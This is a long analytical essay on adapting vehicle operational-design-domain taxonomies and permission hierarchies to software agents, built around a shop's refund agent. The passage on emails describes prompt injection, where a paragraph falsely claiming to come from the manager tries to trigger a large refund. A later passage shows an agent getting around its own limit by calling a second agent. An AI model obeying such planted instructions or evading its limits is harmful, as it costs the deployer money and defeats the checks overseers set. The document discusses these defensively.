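A serious objection to applying this distinction to software agents is that a general-purpose language model has no designed domain. A carmaker designs a driving system for particular conditions, whereas a company that releases such a model expects people to use it for poems, tax questions and refunds alike. The shop therefore writes the only description of operating conditions, and bases it on its own circumstances. The ODD and the TOD are then the same document, so there is nothing to learn from comparing them.

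The evidence partly supports this. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), most algorithm assessments audit general properties without considering an operational envelope. Deployers also determine much of what an agent does. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) reports an experiment that held the model fixed and varied only its operating context. There were 4.11 critical failures per evaluation with a poor context, 1.33 with a structured one and 1.56 with a "hardened" one.

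But that result also shows why the agent, rather than the model, should be compared with a vehicle. An ODD belongs to a complete driving system, and the same model can be safe enough in one agent and unacceptable in another. People design and test the agent as a whole, with its instructions, tools and harness. Its builder has always tested it under some conditions, even if nobody wrote them down, and the studies by Shi and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues show how far those conditions can be from the ones in which the agent is used. This is true even if the shop builds the agent itself.

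However, the objection is right about what shops are likely to write. "The agent may refund up to £100" is a permission and doesn't imply that anyone has tested refunds of that size. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) includes both permissions and tested limits in its version of the ODD. Its example is a robot that can physically navigate a crowded hospital corridor but is barred from it at certain hours. The paper treats the ODD as a certified set of conditions, and any operation outside it voids the guarantees. A shop that writes only permissions has rules like the hospital's but no certified conditions to support them.

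The TOD and the COD apply to agents with little change, but the ODD applies only if somebody records what they tested. For military agents, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testers should specify the envelope. For vehicles, ASAM notes that many regulators require the manufacturer to describe the ODD and the operator to keep within it. Similarly, the refund agent's developer would write down the tested conditions, and the shop would describe its own systems and customers and use the agent only where the two descriptions match. A shop that builds its own agent has both jobs and should keep two documents.

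The descriptions of these conditions go out of date separately. Shakeri points out that a vehicle's ODD changes whenever its sensors or design change. Likewise, if the developer moves the refund agent to a new model, the old test results no longer describe it, even though the shop's systems, customers and £100 limit are the same.

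## Scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements in software

PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 separate scenery from dynamic elements by whether a thing can move within a limited time. Dynamic elements are movable objects and actors "within the DDT timeframe", where DDT stands for the dynamic driving task. Neither standard specifies the timeframe's length, but the task excludes trip planning, so the timeframe presumably runs from a split second to the length of a journey. A parked car is a dynamic element because it could pull out during that time, whereas a building is scenery even if somebody plans to demolish it next year.

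Both standards adapted the definition from *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving*, by Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues, which calls an element dynamic if it is moving or has the energy and ability to move. The paper counts weather and light as scenery because it describes a snapshot only milliseconds old, and rain barely changes in that time. A driving task lasts long enough for rain to start and stop, which may be why both standards give weather its own branch.

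### Traffic lights, phone signals and the vehicle's own speed

Ulbrich and colleagues count a traffic light as scenery even though its signal changes, because they require scenery only to stay in place. A variable speed limit sign is scenery for the same reason.

*6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen et al., 2020) describes a model that sorts a traffic scene into six layers, mainly for use in testing. An object's properties may be in different layers, but each property should be in only one. For example, a traffic light is in the layer for roads and traffic guidance, while its current colour is in a layer for digital information.

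Scholtes and colleagues classify a tree by its current state. A standing tree is a roadside structure, a falling tree is a dynamic object, and a tree lying across the road is a temporary modification. The time limit for "temporary" is harder to define. An earlier version of the model used one day, but Scholtes and colleagues found a handbook with a category for temporary road markings that last more than 180 days. They decided against a fixed threshold.

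Connectivity is in the same branch as the weather because both are conditions rather than objects, not because of whether they move. Khastgir notes that such conditions can affect everything an automated vehicle does, from perceiving and planning to steering and communicating. A weak phone signal, like fog, surrounds the vehicle and hampers it but isn't something the vehicle could hit.

The dynamic branch includes both traffic and the vehicle's own speed. The developer can limit the speed but not the traffic, so the branch mixes what the system does with the conditions it operates in. This is a bigger problem for an agent than for a vehicle, because an agent's envelope is mostly about what the agent does.

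### A mapping for the refund agent

Applying the three branches to software requires an equivalent of physical movement, and the most plausible one is change during the task. Scenery then consists of the systems an agent works with, their interfaces and their schemas (the agreed names and formats of the data). Environmental conditions are load, latency (the delay before a system replies) and rate limits (caps on how many requests the agent may send in a given period). Dynamic elements are users, other agents and jobs that are already running.

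For the shop's refund agent, the result might look like this:

| Branch | On the road | For the refund agent | A limit the shop might write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type, lane markings | Order database, payments interface, format of a refund request | Version 3 of the payments interface only |
| Environmental conditions | Fog, phone signal | Reply times, rate limits, load on a sale day | The payments interface replies within 10 seconds |
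| Dynamic elements: others | Cyclists, parked cars | Customers, staff, a stock-taking program that updates orders | No member of staff has the same order open |
| Dynamic elements: the system itself | Speed, manoeuvres | Refunds and replies | At most £100 per order |

The shop's original envelope had no limits on the interface version, reply times or staff. Someone working through the taxonomy's branches would be prompted to consider these limits. For example, if a staff member refunds the cracked kettle while the agent is reading the order, the customer may be paid twice.

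The environmental row corresponds much more to connectivity than to weather. Connectivity entries are optional for many vehicles, but they would be required for the refund agent, which can do nothing without a connection.

There is some evidence that agents cope differently with the different branches. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, partly on customer-service tasks that include refunds. They disturbed the tasks in ways that come close to the three branches:

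- They changed the interface, for example by renaming or reformatting fields.
- They made about a fifth of operations fail, with faults in the interface, the login or the tool call.
- They reworded the instructions without changing the meaning.

They then divided each model's success rate under a disturbance by its normal success rate. Most models scored near the maximum for interface changes and faults, but rewording hurt some models much more than others. A shop that tested its agent only with slow replies and renamed fields could therefore miss the effect of rewording, the disturbance most likely to expose a weak model. The tests covered only some of the changes that agents meet in practice, so the high scores for interface changes and faults may overstate how robust the models are.

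Other testers group the disturbances differently. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) lists a changed schema as a fault, along with timeouts, rate limits and out-of-date data. Rabanser and colleagues put interface changes in a separate category called the environment, although these changes would be scenery under the mapping above. Gupta also records whether a retry can work, a useful addition to the environmental branch. A retry may succeed after a timeout or a temporary rate limit, but not after the provider has suspended the account.

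### Four hard cases

The agent might check a courier's web page, which the courier's staff edit during the day, to see whether a parcel has arrived. The rule for traffic lights would class the whole page as scenery, because the page keeps its address while its content changes. It works better to divide the page as Scholtes and colleagues divide the light, with the address and layout as scenery and the current content as a dynamic element. This is because the page can contain any text, whereas the vehicle's designers know all of a traffic light's few states in advance.

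The shop also needs to know who can edit the page, because a page that nobody has edited for a year looks the same as one that nobody can edit. Ulbrich and colleagues describe a similar problem with the sensors of their time, which couldn't distinguish a statue from a pedestrian standing still.

An interface that changes version overnight is easier to classify. A refund takes only a minute or two, so the interface stays the same during each one and counts as scenery. The new version is like roadworks that appeared before the morning's first trip. The shop can handle the change by specifying the interface version in the envelope. It shouldn't rely on the agent to adapt. Most models coped well with renamed fields, but those changes left the meaning of the data intact, and a new version may not. If the old version took amounts in pence and the new one takes pounds, a request for 3800, meant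 as £38, would become a refund of £3,800, and a harness that still counted in pence would let it through.

For an agent that works through the night, the same interface changes during the task, so it is dynamic. An author can't classify it without knowing how long the task takes.

The refund agent might also write a file of notes, such as "this customer reported a broken kettle in March", and read it in later sessions. The file seems to be scenery because it doesn't change while the agent is reading it, but the agent wrote it, and a mistake in it can affect every session that relies on it. The six-layer model has no place to record who wrote the file, because Scholtes and colleagues deliberately leave out causes. They classify a toppling traffic cone the same way whether the wind or a construction vehicle knocked it over. The cause matters for the notes file because the agent shouldn't treat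 its own old guess as independent evidence.

An email is the most difficult case because it contains both data about an order and an instruction from the customer. Road signs also combine information and instructions, but there is a limited set of them and the law fixes what each one means. An email can contain any instruction, including a paragraph that claims to come from the shop's manager. Such a paragraph is an example of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that a model will read. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, current language models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt". Listing emails under dynamic elements does not create that boundary.

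The six-layer model could provide a partial remedy. Scholtes and colleagues class a traffic jam as a set of dynamic objects and a wireless message about the jam as digital information, and they stress that this separation matters most when the message is wrong. Similarly, the shop could store a customer's claim that the manager approved a large refund separately from the manager's own record of approvals, and the harness would check only the manager's record.

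### The argument that the split fails

These cases point to a more general objection, which is that the three branches suit driving because of facts about driving that don't hold for software. The argument has three premises:

1. The branches assume that the system performs one fixed task.
2. They assume that the system doesn't rebuild its surroundings.
3. They assume that conditions matter more than actions.

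If agents break all three assumptions, the argument goes, there is no reason to sort their conditions in this way.

The driving task consists of the same activities on every trip, so the standards can use a single timeframe for judging movement. A general-purpose agent may answer a question in five seconds and then spend all night moving a database, so nothing counts as scenery for every job it does. This is a good reason not to write a single envelope for a general-purpose agent, but it doesn't apply to the refund agent, which has only one task.

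Farm machines are somewhere in between. In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) propose a scheme for autonomous tractors and harvesters, which drive only to get other work done. They derive its attributes from a use case, such as tilling a field of wheat stubble. A company could do the same for an agent with ten well-defined jobs, but it would have to write ten envelopes. The objection succeeds for an agent that accepts any request, because nobody can list the jobs.

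A car barely changes the road it drives on, but a software agent may rewrite the records it works from. Farm machines also change their surroundings, as when a harvester turns standing wheat into stubble. Felske and colleagues therefore add a category called "process" next to scenery. Each entry has a starting value, a trigger and an end value. For example, crop height goes from 70 cm to 20 cm when the crop meets the cutter bar.

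The refund agent's main entry would state that an order changes from "paid" to "refunded £60" when the payments interface confirms the refund. The shop could then write a rule for orders in the "refunded £60" state, specifying what to do when a customer asks for another £60.

They also change the test that separates scenery from the environment. Scenery is what people can alter with a finite amount of effort, and the environment is what they can't reasonably alter, such as sunlight. The environment still includes dust that the machine itself raises. An agent can also affect its own environmental conditions, because each request uses up part of its rate limit, and a burst of requests may leave it unable to send the next one.

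The farming scheme works when someone can list the changes in advance. Felske and colleagues demonstrate it on constructed examples of cultivation and wheat harvesting, where the purpose of the job is to reach a known end state. A refund also has a known end state, but an agent with a command line can change a file in almost any way, so a list of triggers and end values couldn't cover all the possible changes.

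A car steers, accelerates and brakes on every road, so its safety depends largely on where and in what weather it drives. Khastgir can therefore leave behaviours other than speed optional. A software agent's actions differ much more from one another. For example, a shop's agent can read an order or refund it under identical conditions, but only the refund can lose the shop money.

Vehicle engineers deal with most behaviour separately from operating conditions. ISO distinguishes an ODD, which describes those conditions, from a test scenario, which also describes what the vehicle and other road users do. Testers derive scenarios from the ODD and then add behaviours from a library. An agent's developer could similarly keep a separate list of permitted actions alongside the description of conditions.

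The list of actions wouldn't be enough alone. In the customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues, the most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Issuing refunds was part of the job, so a rule that only allowed or forbade them wouldn't have prevented these errors. Whether £38 is the right refund depends on the order, which is a condition.

This premise is therefore the most serious problem with copying the vehicle taxonomy unchanged, but it doesn't make the branches useless. An agent's envelope needs a fourth, mandatory branch for actions.

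### Equal weight and actions that nobody can undo

PAS 1883 treats all attributes as equally important, which makes sense for deciding whether a vehicle is inside its domain but does not account for how much harm an exit would do. This may not matter much for a vehicle, since a moving car can cause irreversible harm at almost any moment and there is a good case for taking every exit seriously. An agent, however, spends much of its time reading and drafting, and only some of its actions are hard to undo.

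Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, and 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.

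These are a model's judgements of single calls, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where it's often easy to restore an earlier version of a file. A far larger share of the refund agent's calls would be hard to undo. In the kettle example, the agent read an order, paid a refund and sent a reply. The shop can't recall the reply, and it might have to ask the customer to return a mistaken refund.

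Equal weighting is therefore a poor way to summarise an agent's test results. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They calculate a separate safety score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

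Severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. Two agents can still get the same score when their violations differ in ways that matter to the shop. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 1 − (0.04 × 0.25), and an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks scores 1 − (0.01 × 1). Both equal 0.99. The shop should therefore look at frequency and severity separately, and Rabanser and colleagues report both.

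The shop can still treat all limits equally when it decides whether the agent is inside its envelope, but how soon each limit is checked should depend on what the agent is about to do. If the agent only reads an email in Polish, the shop can find this in the logs the next day and lose nothing. If the agent is about to pay a refund because of that email, the harness has to check the language first.

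The envelope needs to record whether the shop can undo each action, and for how long. A check at the end of the day is too late if the payments company lets the shop cancel a refund only within an hour.

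## Domain taxonomies proposed for other AI systems

Several groups have adapted the ODD for AI systems that don't drive cars. Rail engineers kept the branches for scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. People writing about AI in general mostly dropped those branches and listed applications, users and permissions instead.

### Khlaaf's taxonomy for general AI systems

Heidy Khlaaf made an early attempt in March 2023 with *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits. Khlaaf borrowed the idea of categories and subcategories from NHTSA's framework for automated vehicles, but replaced the roads and weather with five new categories:

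- Application or domain lists 17 fields of use, including law, health, finance, commerce and defence. Its purpose is to show where the stakes are high. A company that uses one model in several fields needs a separate risk assessment for each.
- Users and agents covers the people around the system. ("Agents" here means humans.) They include end users, the owners of the model and its data, the people whose data it uses, and those who label the training data. Khlaaf also lists nine roles for a "human in the loop", because companies often point to such a person without explaining what the person is supposed to do.
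- Vector covers the places where harm can enter or spread, such as sensors, training data, input data, source code, interfaces and maintenance.
- Protected characteristics lists 19 attributes, such as age, race, disability and language, because AI systems disproportionately harm protected groups.
- Assets covers what an organisation could lose: computing power, data, tools, parts of the system, staff, money and physical property. It brings security risks into the assessment.

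Khlaaf bases the argument for defining an envelope on the meaning of risk. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. Both depend on what people are using the system for. A general-purpose model has so many uses, and therefore so many possible harms, that Khlaaf calls evaluating its risk "intractable" without an envelope. Aviation authorities face a similar problem and solve it by certifying particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general.

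This argument is right about risk in the strict sense, but developers can still learn useful things about a model before anyone chooses an application, such as how often it obeys instructions hidden in an email. That rate becomes a risk only when somebody connects the model to something valuable. If the shop's refund agent obeys a hidden instruction, the shop may lose £100, but an agent that can edit hospital records could do much more damage at the same rate.

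To use the taxonomy, assessors describe a hazard, fill in one field for each category, and rate the hazard's severity and frequency. They then add safeguards and rate it again. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer classifier misses cancers on darker skin because its training data didn't represent them properly. In another, a calculation error in a car's planning software replaces the speed limit with an invalid value, and the car accelerates out of control.

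The refund agent might misread an email in Polish and pay the wrong amount. For this hazard, the application is commerce, the user is a customer, the vector is input data, the protected characteristic is language, and the asset is money. Working through these fields would have helped the shop, because its original envelope didn't mention languages.

However, the taxonomy is closer to a checklist of hazards than to an ODD. "Language" prompts the shop to think about Polish, but the taxonomy doesn't specify which conditions are allowed, so the shop would have to add "English only" itself as a safeguard. The checklist is also very large. Khlaaf asks assessors to go through all the subcategories and consider how they interact. Even with the application fixed as commerce, there are more than 36,000 ways to choose one entry from each of the other four categories.

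The frequency ratings are another weak point, because they may be little more than guesses. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood outside the paper's scope and treats it as an open problem, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

### The World Economic Forum's profile for agents

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini and published in May, is specifically about software agents. It proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a record of what one agent may do in one workflow. An organisation that uses the same agent for refunds and for ordering stock would write two profiles. Each has seven sections:

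| Section | What it records | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's purpose, and tasks inside and outside it | The owner of the deployment |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, types of data, languages, jurisdictions | The organisation using the agent, with its IT or data staff |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, and who approves the serious ones | The deployment owner, with risk or compliance staff |
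| D. Controls and enforcement | How software enforces each limit | Engineers |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests the agent must pass before release, and before it gets more authority | The organisation using the agent, with developers and subject experts |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What the agent does in use, what goes wrong, and what people change | Operations staff |
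| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the agent, and when they must review it | Governance or risk staff |

Developers also supply a technical description of the agent, including its intended uses and known limitations, so the profile combines the developer's account with the shop's.

Section C is effectively the fourth branch, for actions, that the vehicle taxonomy needed when it was mapped directly onto software. It includes a register of "consequential events", which are outputs with a significant legal, financial, safety or similar impact. For each one, the organisation records why it matters, whether it can be reversed, which check applies, who approves it and where to send problems. The World Economic Forum recommends stricter limits for irreversible actions.

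The profile makes an agent's authority depend on evaluation. The organisation first assigns the deployment a risk level, which determines how much evidence it needs. The agent must meet the resulting test thresholds before release, and then starts with conservative permissions. To extend them, the organisation needs new test results, stable behaviour in real use and fresh approval. It must also record which version of the system produced the evidence, so that nobody relies on results from an older configuration.

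For example, the shop might start the refund agent with a limit of £20 and require a staff member to approve anything larger. Suppose the agent then makes 300 refunds without an error. If future refunds resemble those, the shop can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. But refunds between £20 and £100 may involve different products and attract more fraud. Before raising the limit, the shop should test those cases separately or look at how the agent handled the ones that staff approved.

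This profile gives the evidence for each limit, unlike an envelope that lists only permissions. The organisation sets the thresholds, so a careless organisation could still set them too low.

When one agent calls another, the agent that receives the request may use only the permissions that both agents have. If a refund agent with a £100 limit calls a payments agent with a £500 limit, the limit for that request is £100. Without this rule, the refund agent could get around its own limit by asking the payments agent to pay.

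The operating context in Section B lists systems and users, so it covers much of what a driving taxonomy would call scenery and some dynamic elements. It has no entry for load or response times, which correspond to environmental conditions. The World Economic Forum recommends testing agents with failing tools, but a shop that filled in only the listed fields might never write down how long the agent should wait for the payments interface.

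The profile's sponsors call it an early contribution to standardisation. They based it on working groups, workshops and interviews, and report no trial of the finished profile. They also mention related work, including a framework in which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation set different expectations for agents in different deployment settings.

### INSYTE's grades for an environment

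*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme for classifying AI systems on eight dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5. Two of the dimensions grade the operating environment, which may be physical or digital, instead of listing what it contains.

Diversity depends on how many types of element the environment contains and how much they interact. Elements include objects, people, other software agents, physical conditions, and rules. At Level 0 the system is alone in its environment. Level 2 has a few types of element, usually fewer than five, and few interactions. Level 4 has many of both. At Level 5 the types and their possible interactions are unbounded.

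Dynamism depends on the frequency, speed and magnitude of change. At Level 0, nothing significant changes while the system is operating. At Level 3, all three factors are medium. At Level 4, one is high, and at Level 5, two or three are.

The refund agent deals with customers, staff, orders, a payments interface, a stock-taking program and the shop's refund rules. These interact constantly, so the agent is probably at Level 4 for diversity. Another assessor might choose Level 5 because an email can contain anything. A new version of the payments interface that switches from pence to pounds would be a rare but very large change. If the shop expects changes like that, the agent is at least at Level 4 for dynamism.

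These grades avoid one of the difficulties with dividing software into scenery and dynamic elements. An assessor only has to judge how often, how fast and how much the environment changes, not whether a web page is fixed or moving. But a harness can't determine from "Level 4" whether to accept an email in Polish, so the grades are more useful for comparing two environments, such as a developer's test system at Level 2 and a real shop at Level 4, than for setting a boundary.

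Porter and colleagues count only the parts of the environment that the system can perceive. This makes sense for describing what a system has to process, but it could miss dangers the system can't perceive. For example, if a staff member has the same order open as the agent and the agent can't see this, the customer may receive two refunds, but the staff member doesn't add to the score.

Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried INSYTE on systems such as robotaxis, medical triage tools and air traffic control, but none tried it on a customer-service agent. Seven took part in the first round and nine in the second, after the designers had clarified the wording. The share who said the process took "some effort" or less rose from 57% to 100%, although the two rounds had different participants. Fifteen of the 16 thought INSYTE could be useful in their work. The study measured usability and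 perceived usefulness, not whether two people would give the same system the same grades.

### Rail, and the argument about names

*Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025), also called DIN DKE SPEC 99004, from the German standards body DIN, is the closest to the car taxonomies. It came out of a research project on AI for trains, according to DIN's *safe train*. The specification keeps all three branches of the car taxonomies and adds a life cycle for the ODD, from the first concept through design and testing to operation and monitoring.

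DIN includes three example uses: detecting obstacles, driving trains remotely, and inspecting trains for maintenance. The last isn't a driving task, and the definition of an ODD in rail is correspondingly wider than SAE's. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the domain in which "a given AI system", or a feature of one, is designed to function.

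The specification lists ten purposes of an ODD. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, see these as attributes that any AI system should have. They single out limit detection, which means working out what sensors or data a system needs to tell whether it is inside its expected conditions. Data scientists call a similar problem data drift, which occurs when the inputs a system receives in use become significantly different from its training data.

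One example of a non-driving ODD is for a model that looks for defects in photographs of welds. Experts set limits on image brightness and allowed the part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and to be up to 5 mm out of position. This works well because the task is narrow and the limits are physical quantities. It's much harder to write equivalent limits for a customer's email.

Other rail researchers reject the ODD. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, object to the words "specifically designed to function" in its definition, because engineers assemble trains from existing designs. They also worry about the number of combinations of conditions. Ten conditions that may each be present or absent, such as rain and darkness, give 1,024 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. They prefer an "operational domain model", which lists the hazards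 of an area and turns each into a requirement. Such a model would require operation in rain and operation in the dark, without treating rain in the dark as a separate case.

The objection about existing designs also applies to agents built on general-purpose models. The answer in both cases is that people can test the assembled system and record the conditions. The objection about combinations is about testing, because an author can write a short ODD with one limit per condition, but testers still have to decide which combinations to try. Listing the conditions separately doesn't make the combinations safe. *New definition and specification of Operational Design Condition for autonomous railway system* (Louhichi and Sassi, 2023) gives the example of a sensor that is blinded by low sun only when the road is wet.

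Researchers who work on autonomous ships use the term "operational envelope" instead of ODD because, Louhichi and Sassi explain, such ships will always combine human and automatic control. An ODD describes the conditions in which the automation works, and a ship's envelope also specifies who is in control under each set of conditions. Louhichi and Sassi have the same concern about trains but choose the term "operational design condition". It adds human and system capabilities to the ODD, because a train can be within its ODD and still be in danger if its sensors fail to detect something or a person misunderstands what the train is doing.

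This is a good reason to think of a software agent's limits as an envelope. The refund agent might pay up to £100 on its own, pay up to £300 with a staff member's approval, and pass anything larger to staff. The World Economic Forum's list of permitted, conditional and prohibited actions includes this division of control, which a description of the agent's surroundings would leave out.

### What the schemes keep and add

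| Scheme | Vehicle branches that survive | What it adds | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khlaaf | None as such | Application, users, vectors, protected characteristics, assets | Three illustrative hazards |
| World Economic Forum | Parts of scenery and dynamic elements, as systems and users | Authority, evidence, named owners, approvals | No trial reported |
| INSYTE | None as lists; two grades cover the environment | Design, functions and independence from humans | 16 people tried it and rated it |
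| DIN | All three | A life cycle, and uses other than driving | Three example uses |
| Louhichi and Sassi | The whole ODD | Human and system capabilities | An application to a rural train, planned in 2023 |

Taxonomies for other AI systems keep more of the vehicle branches when the system operates in the physical world. The biggest omission from those for general AI systems and agents is environmental conditions. Khlaaf and the World Economic Forum both add categories for people and consequences, which a refund agent needs, but neither has a category for slow or overloaded services. A shop could start with the World Economic Forum's profile and add one to Section B.

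INSYTE seems to have the best evidence from users, but that evidence doesn't show that classifying a system makes it safer. Researchers could test this for the agent profile by giving similar agents to several teams, having only some of the teams write a profile, and counting the harmful actions the agents then take.

The schemes also rely on nested lists to describe an environment. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which uses "ODD" for the target environment of any AI system, argues that such environments are too complex for tree-like structures and need a form that can also record the logical relationships between things.

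## Hierarchies of attributes and what they imply

Vehicle taxonomies arrange their attributes in trees, so a person defining a domain can write "junctions" instead of listing every kind of roundabout and crossroads. Khastgir lets that person choose the level of detail. A city council might use general terms in a tender, while a manufacturer uses more specific ones in its safety case.

But an author who names a higher-level attribute must comply with everything beneath it, including entries that the ODD never mentions. ISO's draft standard (2022) gives the example of rain. If a vehicle can handle only light rain, its ODD has to say so, because listing just "rainfall" would mean claiming that the vehicle can also drive through a cloudburst.

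The draft applies the obligation only to "pre-defined" sub-attributes, and the published standard (ISO, 2023) keeps that qualification. The qualification presumably protects authors from being responsible for entries that others add later.

### What "no junctions" excludes

Exclusions pass down the tree in the same way. ASAM's concept paper includes an example ODD that allows motorways but declares junctions unsuitable, and every type of junction inherits the exclusion. In Khastgir's taxonomy, this exclusion rules out 15 entries. Ten are roundabouts, counting those with and without signals separately. The other five are T-junctions, Y-junctions, staggered junctions, crossroads and grade-separated junctions.

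Grade-separated junctions, where roads cross at different heights, cause a problem because most motorway interchanges are of this type. Read literally, the example lets the vehicle onto a motorway but puts it outside its domain at the first interchange. ASAM was only illustrating inheritance, but someone writing a real domain definition could easily make the same mistake, because "junctions" brings crossroads to mind and the line doesn't show what else the word covers.

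The exception "no junctions except grade-separated ones" would fix this. ASAM quotes a 2020 paper from MUSICC, a project that built a catalogue of driving scenarios. The paper argues that a hierarchy is useful only if ODD authors can write exceptions like this. Otherwise they have to specify every lowest-level entry in all but the simplest ODDs. Here, the author would have to replace one line with 14.

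### When parent and child are related in different ways

Inheritance makes sense when the lower entry is a kind of the higher one. A mini-roundabout is a kind of roundabout, so a rule about all roundabouts applies to it. ASAM criticises existing taxonomies because they often mix this relation with others, with no formal indication of which one applies.

PAS 1883 has several examples. The entries under "drivable area" include its geometry, signs and surface, but a surface is an aspect of a drivable area, not a kind of one. Under "lane specification", Khastgir lists a set of kinds (lane type), a count (number of lanes) and a measurement (lane dimensions).

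The obligation to comply with everything below a named attribute is hard to interpret for "positioning", which has Galileo, GLONASS and GPS beneath it. If an author names only "positioning", the vehicle might need all three satellite systems or just any one of them. A vehicle has to tolerate rain but relies on a satellite signal, so "all" could mean different things in the two cases.

Roundabouts are another example. Khastgir lists them as a branch of junctions separate from intersections, but a note describes them as a special type of intersection. If an ODD allows junctions except intersections, the vehicle may use roundabouts according to the list but not according to the note.

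To fix this, ASAM proposes a strict tree in which every link means "is a type of". A sports car is a type of car, which is a type of vehicle. Each entry is then a subset of its parent, and entries under the same parent ideally don't overlap. Under this rule, roundabouts would either move beneath intersections or be excluded from the definition of an intersection.

ASAM also puts attributes and parameters in separate trees. An attribute, such as rain, is either in the ODD or not. A parameter, such as rainfall rate in mm/h or droplet size in millimetres, is a measured quantity that describes an attribute. Parameters can also define an attribute. In one example, "heavy rain" holds when the rainfall rate is above 5 mm/h and the droplets are larger than 1 mm. An author can then exclude heavy rain by name, and a program can use the measurements to determine whether it is raining heavily.

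The strict tree has no place for some useful facts, such as that a road has a surface, so these have to be recorded outside it. The rule is also hard to follow consistently. In the concept paper's sample, every link in the connectivity tree is labeled "subclass of", yet one of the entries is "obstruction", which isn't a type of connectivity. ASAM left the method of linking parameters to attributes for the eventual standard. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of that standard in April 2025, with a data model that covers how taxonomies and related concepts connect.

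Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, instead encoded ISO 34503 as a tree of parts, in which an ODD has scenery, an environment and dynamic elements. They used Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Their record for lanes holds yes-or-no entries for seven lane types, along with a lane width in metres and a speed limit. The tree follows the standard closely, so nobody has to reorganise the standard. But it has no single setting for lane type, so the person writing the ODD, or a default in the template, has to set each of the seven entries.

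The template also catches some mistakes, because authors can change the values of existing entries but can't invent new ones. But everyone who uses the template has to accept its choices. Skoglund and colleagues accept lane widths from 2.7 to 3.2 m, so an author couldn't enter the 3.7 m minimum from one of Khastgir's examples without changing the template.

### Completeness relative to a taxonomy

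No taxonomy can list everything a vehicle might meet, but ASAM argues that a specification can and should be complete relative to its taxonomy, placing every attribute in the taxonomy either inside or outside the domain. One way to do this is to set a default for attributes the specification doesn't mention.

Without such a default, the Capri trial's checklist fails this test because it has no row for surface contamination. A program could find that gap by comparing the checklist with the taxonomy, but it couldn't find a hazard that is missing from the taxonomy too.

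ASAM suggests measuring completeness as a ratio, such as the number of attributes a specification addresses divided by the number in the taxonomy. Capri's surface conditions score six out of seven. A hierarchy makes this score easy to inflate. If naming a parent counts as addressing its children, an author who wrote "all surface conditions are suitable" would score seven out of seven while allowing the ice and floods that the real checklist excludes. The score is therefore useful for finding omissions, but it is a poor measure of whether anyone thought about the entries.

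Software agents have an advantage here. The shop can list every operation its payments interface offers, so its taxonomy of payment actions can be exhaustive, at least until the supplier adds another. It can't make an exhaustive taxonomy of what customers might write in emails.

### What "may use the payments system" grants

Software permissions also use hierarchies, but inheritance gives the people who write them a different incentive. A carmaker has a reason to be specific, because naming a broad attribute gives it more to test and defend. A shop that names a broad permission saves itself work and gives the agent more power, so it has a reason to be vague.

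Directory trees are the most familiar case. If a harness lets an agent write to a folder, the permission usually covers every file and subfolder inside it, including any created later. These items are inside the folder rather than types of it, so they may have little in common. For example, a folder of refund records might also contain a file with the password to the payments account.

Cloud providers arrange resources in a similar tree. In Google Cloud, an organisation contains folders, folders contain projects, and projects contain resources such as databases. Anyone who receives a role on a folder has it on everything below. Permissions add up, so granting a smaller role on a single database doesn't cancel the inherited one. An administrator needs a separate rule to deny access. Each role is a bundle of operations, so a single grant combines two hierarchies. A role with 30 operations,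 granted on a folder with 200 resources that support them all, amounts to 6,000 individual permissions.

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. The limits are called scopes. In the core standard, a scope is a piece of text, and each service decides what its scopes include, so a reader can't tell from the name alone what a scope covers. GitHub's "repo" scope, for example, covers both the code and the list of people who may work on it.

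The refund agent's owner could easily write something equally broad, such as "the agent may use the payments system". If the payments company offers a typical range of services, that sentence might grant all of this:

| Part of the system | What the agent could do | Needed to refund the £38 kettle? |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Look up any customer's payment | Yes, but only this one |
| Payments | Charge a customer's saved card | No |
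| Refunds | Refund any payment, in full or in part | Yes, but only up to £100 |
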